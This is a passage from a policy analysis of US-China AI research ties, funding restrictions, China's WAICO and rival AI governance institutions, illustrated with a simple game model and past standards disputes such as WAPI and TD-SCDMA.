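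The policy may be meant to reduce a rival's innovation. If a listed company makes radar or surveillance equipment, US officials will count a 10 percent drop in its innovation as a success, and may accept some harm to American firms to achieve it. That reasoning is much weaker for AI safety. A Chinese method for stopping agents from breaking into other people's computers would protect Americans too, so the United States gains little from delaying it, unless the method also makes Chinese models more capable. Patent counts do not distinguish this kind of safety research from work on radar or surveillance.

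### How often Americans and Chinese write AI papers together

Papers with both American and Chinese institutions are a small part of leading AI research. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by Knight for *WIRED*, found 141 such papers at the 2025 conference, or 2.7 percent of the total. The year before, there were 134 out of 4,497, or 3.0 percent. The share fell because the total number of papers grew faster than the number of joint ones. Both conferences took place before the sanctions dispute.

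Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and told The Wire China that US–Chinese partnership in AI had peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told the same outlet that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

Counts of joint papers can mislead, because two countries that publish more will usually publish more together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the co-authorship network from almost two million AI papers with random versions in which each country keeps roughly the same number of partners and joint papers. Between 2000 and 2021, joint work between the United States and China grew in absolute terms but fell further below the level predicted by the random networks. Citations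 between the two countries showed the same pattern.

The divergence began well before 2019, so sanctions cannot fully explain it. Gallo and colleagues also found that the most productive European countries had drifted apart from one another, even though countries such as France and Germany have no sanctions against each other. Large research countries may simply tend to work with smaller neighbours. Political restrictions probably sped up the existing separation, but the network data cannot show by how much.

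Other countries can carry some knowledge between the United States and China. Canada, France and Japan moved closer to both over the period, and all three belong to NAAIMES, the allied network for testing advanced models. The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China.

Scientists can also learn from each other without writing papers together. Meta's open-weight Llama model appeared in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2025. But some of this exchange is weakening too. Cao and colleagues review research which found that from 2016, Chinese scientists became less likely to cite American papers than comparable British ones, though American scientists did not cite Chinese work less.

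Counts of AI safety papers by country are easier to find than counts of joint papers. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 812 Chinese papers on responsible AI in 2025 and 394 American ones, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). The United States had been ahead a year earlier. "Responsible AI" includes fairness and privacy as well as severe risks, and the counts don't measure quality. Even so, an allied group that loses touch with Chinese researchers now misses a large part of this work.

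Collaboration limited to US allies also leaves out a growing share of top AI researchers. A Carnegie China study found that the share working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

### A narrower science agreement and stricter funding rules

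The United States and China signed their first science agreement in 1979. Its supporters often cite a joint study of almost 250,000 pregnancies in China, which showed in 1999 that a small daily dose of folic acid prevents serious birth defects. Doctors around the world now recommend that dose, based partly on data that American scientists could not have collected at home.

The US-China science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024. In December the two governments renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research between government agencies. The renewed agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI, and adds terms on data sharing and researcher safety. Universities can work together without the agreement, so for AI it matters mainly as a sign that both governments still want some scientific contact.

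US funding rules have since become more restrictive. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, announced that it would stop funding work with organisations on a dozen government lists. According to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026), the ban also covers employees of those organisations, and the NSF planned to introduce it in the budget year that began in October. The lists include Nanjing University, so an American professor could not use an NSF grant to work with a colleague there on how to stop chatbots from leaking private data.

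The US defence department, now called the Department of War, expanded its own list the same month. The list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, more than 80 of them Chinese, according to Global Times' *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners* (2026). The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reports that Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are on it for the first time. The department then had 30 American universities audit their foreign ties. A press release reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026) reports more than 80 steps to end relationships. These included "precautionary terminations" with organisations that were not on the list, so universities went further than the rule required, as the IEEE did in 2019.

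A broader proposal from the White House budget office would bar federally funded scientists in every field from joint research with China. Congress has blocked the office from finalizing the rule before 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays *Washington Post* reporting, describes the proposal as extending a law that has applied to NASA since 2011.

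### The Wolf Amendment and China's space programme

That law is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who worried about espionage and human rights. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless the agency first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work would not pass on sensitive technology. It allows projects that involve several countries. In 2013 a NASA centre nevertheless turned Chinese astronomers away from an international conference on distant planets. American astronomers threatened a boycott, Wolf wrote that his law did not cover such meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

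China's space programme advanced quickly under the restriction. It landed a probe on the far side of the Moon in 2019 and a rover on Mars in 2021, and finished its own space station in 2022. By 2025, China had approved Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States, among other institutions, to borrow its Moon samples.

China's leaders approved the plan for a space station in 1992, and the United States had kept China out of the International Space Station long before 2011, so the timing does not support the conclusion that the law backfired. China might have advanced even faster with NASA's help. Still, cutting off one partner, even the strongest, did not stop a large and well-funded programme.

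The effect on collision warnings matters more for safety. Satellites from different countries cross paths, and operators need to know who will move. For years, when a NASA satellite and a Chinese one came too close, NASA sent a note saying it would move its own. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, who led NASA's work on space sustainability, told a congress in Sydney that China's space agency had just contacted NASA first and offered to move its satellite, which he said had never happened before.

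The Wolf Amendment was probably only one reason for the long silence. It does not bind the US military, which tracks satellites and sends warnings to China. NASA also exchanged orbital data with China in 2021 to keep their Mars spacecraft apart. But there had been other misunderstandings. In 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had to avoid satellites of the American company SpaceX twice. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk and knew of no attempt by China to contact it. The two countries had a narrow channel for warnings, but few of the routine working relationships that would help engineers use it.

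### What openness has cost

Scientific contact with China has also led to serious losses, including one from safety work. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed near its launch site and killed at least six people. Engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, led an outside review of the accident and gave China their findings about the rocket's guidance system without an export licence. A congressional committee later concluded that such help could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Loral paid a $14 million penalty in 2002 without admitting wrongdoing. Accident investigation is among the easiest kinds of safety work for rivals to share, but explaining why something failed can still help a military fix it.

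Academic links can also lead to theft. Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University, had studied in California, where he worked on wireless components with US defence funding. He later took trade secrets about the same technology from his American employer and helped set up a competing business with Tianjin University's support. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2020.

The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had co-written three AI papers, on subjects including facial analysis, with people linked to a university run by the Chinese military. Microsoft replied that the work was lawful and public. Nobody stole anything, but an American company had helped train researchers for a foreign military.

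Broad bans on joint research would not have prevented all of these cases. Loral needed a licence and did not get one. Zhang took secrets from a company, which was already a crime. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, did the same, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. Microsoft's papers are the clearest example of a gap that restricting research partners would close.

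Enforcement has also hurt innocent people. The US Justice Department ran a programme called the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. Under it, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with hiding his links to China, and dropped the case a year later. Studies that Cao and colleagues cite found that Chinese scientists with American co-authors published less after the programme began.

The strongest argument for the restrictions is that working together teaches skills that a published paper does not. The World Bank results support this, because the Chinese firms that had worked with Americans were the ones that suffered when they were listed. But if joint work teaches that much, it should also teach safety testing, where both countries benefit. A government that wants to keep those benefits has to judge projects by their subject and partner, which takes more staff than a ban. The NSF was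 trying to do this two years before its new policy. Its head of research security, Rebecca Keiser, introduced case-by-case reviews of grant proposals and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Mervis, 2026, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*).

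## How exclusion can lead to distrust and rival institutions

A country that had no part in writing a standard may still adopt it. Manufacturers worldwide follow European product rules because they want to sell in Europe, and their governments often copy those rules. The countries that write a standard can therefore hope that others will follow without being asked, but whether those others do depends largely on how well they could manage on their own.

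### The joining game

Suppose country A is writing a standard and has to decide whether to let country B help. B then either adopts the standard or writes its own. The payoffs below are invented and show how well each government thinks it does in each outcome.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B helps write A's standard and adopts it | 2.5 | 2 |
| B adopts A's standard without a say | 3 | 1 |
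| Each keeps its own standard | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A would most like B to adopt the standard without a say in it, because A would then get a widely used standard without having to compromise. But B's payoff would be only 1, and it can get 1.5 alone, so it leaves. If A invites B to help set the standard, B joins because it gets 2 instead of 1.5. A therefore gets 2.5 if it includes B and 1.5 if it excludes B.

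If B were weaker and could earn only 0.5 alone, it would adopt A's standard even without a say, and A would get 3 by excluding it. With these payoffs, exclusion backfires when B could earn between 1 and 2 alone. Below that range B adopts the standard anyway, and above it B goes alone even if A invites it.

A usually has to guess how B will react. If p is the chance that B adopts the standard despite having no say, excluding B is worth 3p + 1.5(1 − p) to A on average. Including B is worth 2.5, so A should exclude B only if it believes p is above two-thirds. A could also pay B to follow, for example with cheaper chips, but B would want at least 0.5. That would leave A with at most 2.5, no better than including B.

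China is unlikely to be as weak as the B that earns 0.5 in the game, because it has a huge home market, its own standards bodies and AI models only months behind the best American ones. After Chinese companies lost their say in SERT, the American server test, China wrote its own test, which also fits the game.

Most smaller countries cannot realistically write AI standards alone, but they can join a group led by another country, and a rival organisation gives them another one to choose from. It also makes setting separate standards more valuable for the country that founds it, because that country gains partners.

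### From Bletchley to Shanghai

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the EU, at the first AI safety summit, held in England in November 2023. The declaration recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The governments agreed to work together on understanding those risks but did not commit to any particular test or limit.

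A year later, the ten current members of NAAIMES founded it in San Francisco as a network of AI safety institutes. China was not included, and the US government did not explain why in its fact sheet for the launch. Two months earlier, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had told the Associated Press that officials were still working out which other scientists might come. She also said that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism.

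China also had no equivalent institute when the network was founded in November 2024, which was a practical obstacle to joining. Several Chinese organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart in early 2025, but China is still not a member. The lack of an institute can therefore explain China's absence at the founding better than its absence now.

Meanwhile, Xi Jinping announced China's own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a greater voice for developing countries. It also opposed exclusive groups and barriers to the supply of technology.

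In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed WAICO. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the plan covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and treats the UN as the "main channel" for global rules. In Basu's view, China had previously spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment with standards built in, and now wanted to shape the rules and institutions as well.

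The first 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

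### What WAICO can do

WAICO's members are mostly developing countries. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists the first 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include close partners of China, such as Pakistan and Laos, but also Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam, which work with both China and the West. India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit, is not on the list.

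The founding agreement gives WAICO broad aims and modest machinery. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, describes its main provisions:

- **Membership.** Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria. A Council of all the members approves applications.
- **Functions.** WAICO is to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help build skills, promote open-source software, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI.
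- **Decisions.** Two-thirds of the members must attend a Council session. They decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting.
- **Money.** Members pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union. Companies, individuals and other organisations may also contribute if the Council agrees.
- **Leaving.** A member can withdraw with at least a year's notice.

If 38 countries ratify the agreement, 26 must attend, and 18 votes can carry a disputed decision if everyone present votes. These rules do not give China a veto, but it still has influence as the group's founder, host and strongest AI developer.

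WAICO could begin with very few members, because the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Two countries would then be enough for a Council session, and Magliveras warns that the organisation could become a bilateral arrangement. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian news outlet Vesti.

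Frontier safety is a small part of these plans. The agreement mentions addressing AI risks, but according to SESEC, the three work priorities are building skills, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Testing dangerous capabilities, the main work of NAAIMES, is not among them. China is also the only WAICO member with developers near the frontier. WAICO therefore competes with Western groups for members and influence but does not yet offer a rival set of safety tests.

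WAICO's members also want different things from it. At its first summit, in Beijing in November, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and demanded fair access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. They also called for action against military AI, which is outside WAICO's remit.

The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. For instance, a ministry whose staff train on Chinese models may find it easiest to adopt Chinese specifications when it buys its own system. SESEC compares WAICO's approach to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the approach will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards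 in practice.

### The United Nations as the universal option

China and the United States already both belong to the United Nations, which is open to every state. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is a regular meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss policy.

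The United States opposes the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and many American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

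Neither body has any such control. Magliveras points out that they cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. The US may object more to where the process could lead, or to the UN having any role. Basu notes that the diplomatic part of the US government's AI Action Plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

The universal option has therefore run into a problem that the joining game leaves out, which is that a government may prefer to go its own way even if everyone else would join. It may see little value in international rules, or expect its own technology to become the standard through sales. The game assumes that A prefers a shared standard to two separate ones and disagrees only about who should write it.

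### Fifteen institutions compared

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how these groups differ. They chose 15 prominent international AI institutions and agreements and read a public founding document for each. They coded who may join, and scored how strongly each text emphasised various principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They combined five of these scores into an index:

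orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive number means more emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and a negative number means more on rights and safety. They also rated how widely each institution was open to membership, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body, and gave up to five points for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. These are some of the results:

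| Institution or agreement | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
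| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

WAICO and the 2023 Initiative were the only two of the 15 institutions that combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western or like-minded institutions made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, while six of the other seven did. Guey and colleagues conclude that China is filling a real gap, and they think WAICO is most likely to become a place where developing countries agree on positions before going to larger forums.

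The study has some weaknesses. Guey, Bougault and one other author work in industrial engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a fourth works in its school of social sciences. Their affiliation doesn't make the scores wrong, and they published their data so others can check the scores. But they had not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores, and for WAICO they relied on China's stated plans.

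The index also subtracts safety from development, as if more of one meant less of the other, although China's Action Plan lists both among its principles. An institution that strongly emphasises everything can get nearly the same score as one that emphasises little, so WAICO's +2.0 does not show that it will neglect safety.

The draft dates from June 2026, a month before WAICO's founding. Guey and colleagues correctly predicted that mostly developing countries would join and that the agreement would set no political condition for entry. The agreement's provisions for a secretariat, voting and membership would probably raise WAICO's score for machinery from 1 to at least 4.

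They also predicted that few WAICO members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which ties membership to human rights and democratic values. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of the 37 members, belong to both. But these three countries had already met the Western condition of shared values and still found WAICO worth joining.

### Chinese fears of containment

Chinese officials and state media often present American security policy as a way to hold China back, and some extend this suspicion to AI safety. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Korea Times.

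The same column quotes Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July, where he said AI must stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Xi accepted that AI is dangerous, and objected to one country using that danger to justify restrictions on others.

In the joining game, this kind of suspicion can lead B to refuse even when A invites it. Suppose B fears that A will later use the shared standard to justify new export controls, which would leave B with −1 instead of 2. If B puts the chance of this at q, joining is worth 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q. B can get 1.5 alone, so it refuses if q is more than one-sixth. A small risk is enough because, compared with staying out, B would lose 2.5 by joining if its fear came true and gain only 0.5 otherwise.

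A government might reduce q by promising to keep safety work separate from trade restrictions, but the promise would be hard to believe. CAISI and BIS, which manages the Entity List, are both part of the Commerce Department. Even accurate findings by CAISI about weak safeguards could give BIS, or a member of Congress, an argument for new controls.

Public warnings from Chinese state media are also a bargaining tool, so they are uncertain evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. China has good reasons to portray itself as a victim while it is recruiting members for WAICO. Its suspicion also did not stop it from agreeing to a dialogue on AI with the United States in September 2026.

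### Whether exclusion was the cause

China wanted to write rules for AI long before the institutes' network existed, so the fact that WAICO came after the network doesn't show that the network led to it. In 2017, two years before the Huawei restrictions and seven years before the network was founded, a national plan promised that China would take an active part in governing AI worldwide.

The ambition grew out of a broader change in Chinese foreign policy. After the 2008 financial crisis, many Chinese analysts began to doubt the old principle of keeping a low profile, according to *Shaping AI's Future*, a study of China's role in global AI governance. Under Xi, who took power in 2012, China moved towards seeking leadership. AI looked promising because the institutions to govern it did not exist yet, whereas at the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank China would have had to change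 decades of established practice. Chinese scholars were also discussing how to build new China-led systems of rules alongside the existing ones.

China's absence from the institutes' network cannot have caused its 2023 Initiative, which it announced more than a year before the network existed. The Initiative might have been a response to earlier exclusions. A group of mostly rich democracies had founded GPAI without China in 2020, and the G7 had begun its Hiroshima process in May 2023.

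China built its own organisation, WAICO, even though it was included elsewhere. It has taken part in SC 42 from the start, and it attended the Bletchley summit. It also had influence at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with other countries and then promote them at the UN. That would give China a reason to want WAICO no matter how many other groups admit it.

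Exclusion also does little to explain why Kenya joined, since it belongs to the institutes' network, or why the three GPAI members, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, did. These countries probably wanted what China was offering, such as training, technology and a larger voice. Basu, writing two months before the signing, found that developing countries had not endorsed China's wider vision of AI governance even when they used its products or attended its seminars. Their signatures since then show that they are interested in the organisation, but not necessarily in China's model of state control over technology.

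Another explanation is that the United States left an opening. Basu describes cuts to American cyber diplomacy and the US withdrawal from groups that promoted digital rights and helped countries build cyber skills. An ambitious government might have taken that opening even if no one had excluded it.

Export controls probably cause more of the distrust than exclusion from committees does. The United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, while absence from a testing network deprives them of information and influence. The Bloomberg column also attributes Beijing's fear to blacklists and export controls.

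A 2025 report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference supports the same conclusion. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written under a Chinese scientist and a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, blames export controls and "technological blockades" for weakening countries' willingness to cooperate on safety. Its survey of national efforts lists the network of AI safety institutes among American contributions and contains no complaint that China is outside it. One report doesn't establish the Chinese government's position, but if exclusion from the network were the main grievance, the survey would have been a natural place to raise it.

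Still, export controls are hard to separate from exclusion, because both come from the same American concern about China's rise and Chinese officials object to both. *Shaping AI's Future* also found that geopolitics and the emphasis on liberal democratic values had left China little room to lead in the existing groups. Exclusion strengthened China's case for its own institution and made "every nation needs a seat" a more effective slogan, though it probably did not create China's wish for one.

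Inviting China to join the institutes' network in 2024 would therefore probably not have prevented WAICO, but it might have given Chinese and American evaluators regular contact with each other. The server test is better evidence that exclusion can create a rival, because China had been about to adopt the foreign standard.

### Continued work on technical standards

Chinese and Western engineers have kept working together at ISO and IEC while their governments have built separate political groups. In November 2025, China hosted a plenary meeting of the parent committee of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, in Chengdu. More than 100 delegates attended from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and Russia, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

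The committee set up a group, led by a Chinese expert, on neuromorphic computing, which imitates how brains process information. It also approved a Chinese-led revision of a standard for smart cities. When delegates from Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of a subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, its Chinese chair answered them, and a group of experts is to clarify what the subcommittee covers. The account comes from a Chinese source and emphasises Chinese successes, but it describes an ordinary disagreement that the committee handled through its usual procedure.

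Europe has also kept up direct contact with China. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI standards committee, JTC 21, spoke at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, which opened the day after the WAICO signing. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations behind JTC 21, report that he and Chinese standards officials discussed where their approaches might be compatible and whether they could cooperate on AI governance, testing and methods for writing standards.

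These talks were exploratory, and CEN-CENELEC announced no joint project. But European officials could discuss testing with Chinese counterparts without either side joining the other's political organisation.

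## What competing sets of standards cost

Different AI standards can coexist without much harm if companies can meet all of them with the same work and governments accept one another's results. Otherwise, companies pay to repeat tests and paperwork, governments ignore useful safety findings from the other group of countries, and smaller countries come under pressure to choose a group. Repeated work is the easiest of these problems to see, but ignored findings probably matter most for safety.

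### One developer, three sets of requirements

Suppose a large company in Singapore wants to offer a new chatbot in the EU, California and China. Its model is powerful enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models and California's frontier AI law. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so California's is the main American one here. In China the company would have to register the chatbot, probably through a Chinese partner. The Chinese figures below come from TC260's 2024 requirements.

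| Work | EU | California | China | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Required, with a report to the EU's AI Office | Company publishes a summary of its assessment | No numerical target | One set of results for the EU and California |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Required | Depends on the company's own safety framework | Separate test of refusals | Software and staff, but few of the questions |
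| Acceptable content | No general test | No general test | At least 1,000 questions, with 90 percent of answers acceptable | Very little |
| Training data | Public summary and a copyright policy | Public summary | Staff check at least 4,000 samples, of which 96 percent must be acceptable | The list of data sources, but not the checks |

The company could use one set of severe-misuse tests for two separate reports. It could reuse almost none of this work in China, because the content questions there follow Chinese law and results from English tests are poor evidence of how a model behaves in Mandarin. A Chinese developer that had passed registration at home would still have to do most of the severe-risk work the EU requires.

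The company may also have to repeat tests whose results look reusable. It would probably train the Chinese version further to refuse questions the Chinese state forbids. Extra training can unintentionally weaken a model's other safeguards, so a careful company would rerun some of its severe-misuse tests on that version.

A large developer can afford all this more easily than a small one. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that differing rules act as a trade barrier that favours big established firms, and that one system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) says some companies don't know which rules apply to them or whom to hire to check their compliance. It cites datasets that list more than 200 American AI laws and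 regulations and more than 1,400 international standards related to AI.

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from a policy meeting in April. Some participants thought reconciling rules took effort that organisations could have spent on improving their safety practices, and that small organisations and public agencies suffered most. These are impressions from an anonymous discussion, not measurements.

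A single standard among US allies would remove only part of this work, because the allies regulate differently too. Singapore EDB's *AI to boost global trade by 40 per cent* cites a WTO report that groups the EU with China and Brazil, which are writing specific AI laws, and the United States with Britain and Singapore, which rely more on non-binding principles.

### WAPI, the wireless standard that others could not check

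China has tried to impose its own security standard before. In the early 2000s, Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break, so the Chinese government had companies and research institutes develop an alternative called WAPI. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) describes what followed.

In November 2003 China announced that from December all wireless network equipment made, imported or sold in the country would have to comply with WAPI. The government treated the encryption algorithm as a state secret and gave it to 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Foreign manufacturers had to get it through one of those companies, often a competitor, and feared they would have to reveal their own designs in the process.

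China gave foreign companies until June 2004 to comply. In March, Secretary of State Colin Powell and two other senior US officials wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers to object, and in April Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips. Later that month China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. In return, the United States promised to ease some controls on high-tech exports. Enforcement would have caused trouble in China too, because only one Chinese company had certified products by then. Two Chinese officials admitted that its access points were expensive and didn't work with existing Wi-Fi.

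China then asked ISO and IEC to make WAPI an international standard, in competition with 802.11i, a more secure version of Wi-Fi from the IEEE. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese representatives for a 2004 meeting in Florida. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda and the Chinese delegation walked out. In the March 2006 vote, 8 of 30 countries supported WAPI and 24 of 31 supported 802.11i. InformationWeek reported somewhat different percentages but the same outcome.

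Some countries that voted no objected that China had not disclosed the algorithm, so they could not rule out a hidden way to read encrypted messages. WAPI may have had security advantages, and several countries thought parts of it could improve Wi-Fi, but countries that couldn't test its security had little reason to trust it. The IEEE had offered to combine the two standards, but the talks failed. China blamed the IEEE's lobbying, which some other ISO members had also found intense.

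In the aftermath, China told government buyers to favour domestic wireless technology, and until 2009 it approved no mobile phones with Wi-Fi. IT World Canada's *China pushes WAPI in mobile phones* reports that manufacturers disabled Wi-Fi in the phones they sold there, which slowed the arrival of foreign models and complicated Apple's talks about selling the iPhone in China. WAPI was only part of the reason for the restriction, since Wi-Fi also let customers avoid mobile operators' charges. The WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009) records that Chinese officials then agreed to approve phones with Wi-Fi if the phones also supported WAPI, though the officials said there was no written rule. China withdrew WAPI from the international process in 2011.

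Chinese customers therefore got worse phones, foreign manufacturers paid to redesign their products, and Chinese manufacturers invested in equipment that hardly anyone abroad wanted. Once phones could support both standards, most of the practical problem disappeared.

In the same document, the United States complained that China did not recognise results from accredited foreign laboratories when it certified products. A company could have a device tested at one of these laboratories and still have to pay for another test in China. AI developers could face the same problem, and governments that reject foreign test results may also miss warnings about dangerous models. If a Chinese laboratory found that a widely used model helped people attack power grids, American officials who distrusted the laboratory might wait for their own tests before acting.

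### TD-SCDMA, the network that China built anyway

China took its own standard for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, TD-SCDMA, much further than WAPI. A government institute developed it with technology from the German company Siemens, and the ITU accepted it as one of five 3G standards. China was partly trying to avoid patent fees. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014) reports that Japanese companies that had stayed out of the main second-generation standard had to pay fees of 6 to 10 percent of a phone's price.

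China's government protected TD-SCDMA from competition until the standard was ready. As a result, 3G service in China began only in 2009, eight years after the rival W-CDMA standard entered commercial use elsewhere. China Mobile, the largest operator, wanted W-CDMA because it fitted its existing network, but the government made it use TD-SCDMA and assigned the international standards to its two competitors.

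Few phones worked with TD-SCDMA at first. At the end of 2012, China Mobile had 71 percent of China's 2G customers but only 38 percent of its 3G customers, according to Marukawa's figures. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) estimated the company's total investment at 200 billion yuan, or about $32 billion. By then, China Mobile had decided to phase out the network after five years, according to RCR Wireless News' *RIP*.

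The extra cost of a separate standard was only the part of the $32 billion that China Mobile could have saved with W-CDMA, because it would have had to build some kind of 3G network anyway. China Mobile also lost customers, and everyone in China waited years for faster service. Most of the burden fell on China Mobile and Chinese users. Foreign suppliers lost some sales, but several also helped develop TD-SCDMA.

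Duncan Clark, a telecoms consultant in Beijing, told Knowledge at Wharton that Chinese officials would never admit the mistake but were increasingly aware of it. They stuck with Chinese technology but made the next standard, TD-LTE, much easier to combine with others. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted it, and China Mobile's phones for the new network worked with five different standards. China has since gone further and now supports a single 6G standard.

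Marukawa argues that the cost of a split depends on how hard it is to switch between standards. Choosing the wrong standard was expensive for customers and manufacturers when a phone worked with only one, but it hardly mattered once a cheap chip could handle several. For AI, the equivalent would be one set of tests that produces reports for regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing. Software could make this work where the standards differ only in format, but not where governments want different behaviour from the model or keep the test questions secret.

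### What the economic estimates measure

Economists have put numbers on similar kinds of division, though not on AI standards themselves. The closest estimate concerns rules on sending data across borders. Andrenelli (2025), in *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*, a joint report of the OECD and the WTO, compares hypothetical changes in those rules and warns that it does not offer precise measurements. As ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025) explains, it combines a survey of businesses and statistical estimates with the WTO's model of world trade. The OECD and its summary of the conclusions give these results:

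| Change in data rules | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No country regulates data flows | Just over −2% | Nearly −1% |
| All countries allow data flows with safeguards | +3.6% | +1.77% |
| Each geopolitical bloc is stricter with the others | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country restricts data flows | −8.45% | −4.53% |

Removing all the rules lowers GDP in the model because people trust foreign services less, and the lost trust outweighs the savings on compliance. Shared safeguards do better than any other option, so the estimate supports adopting them rather than scrapping regulation to avoid fragmentation.

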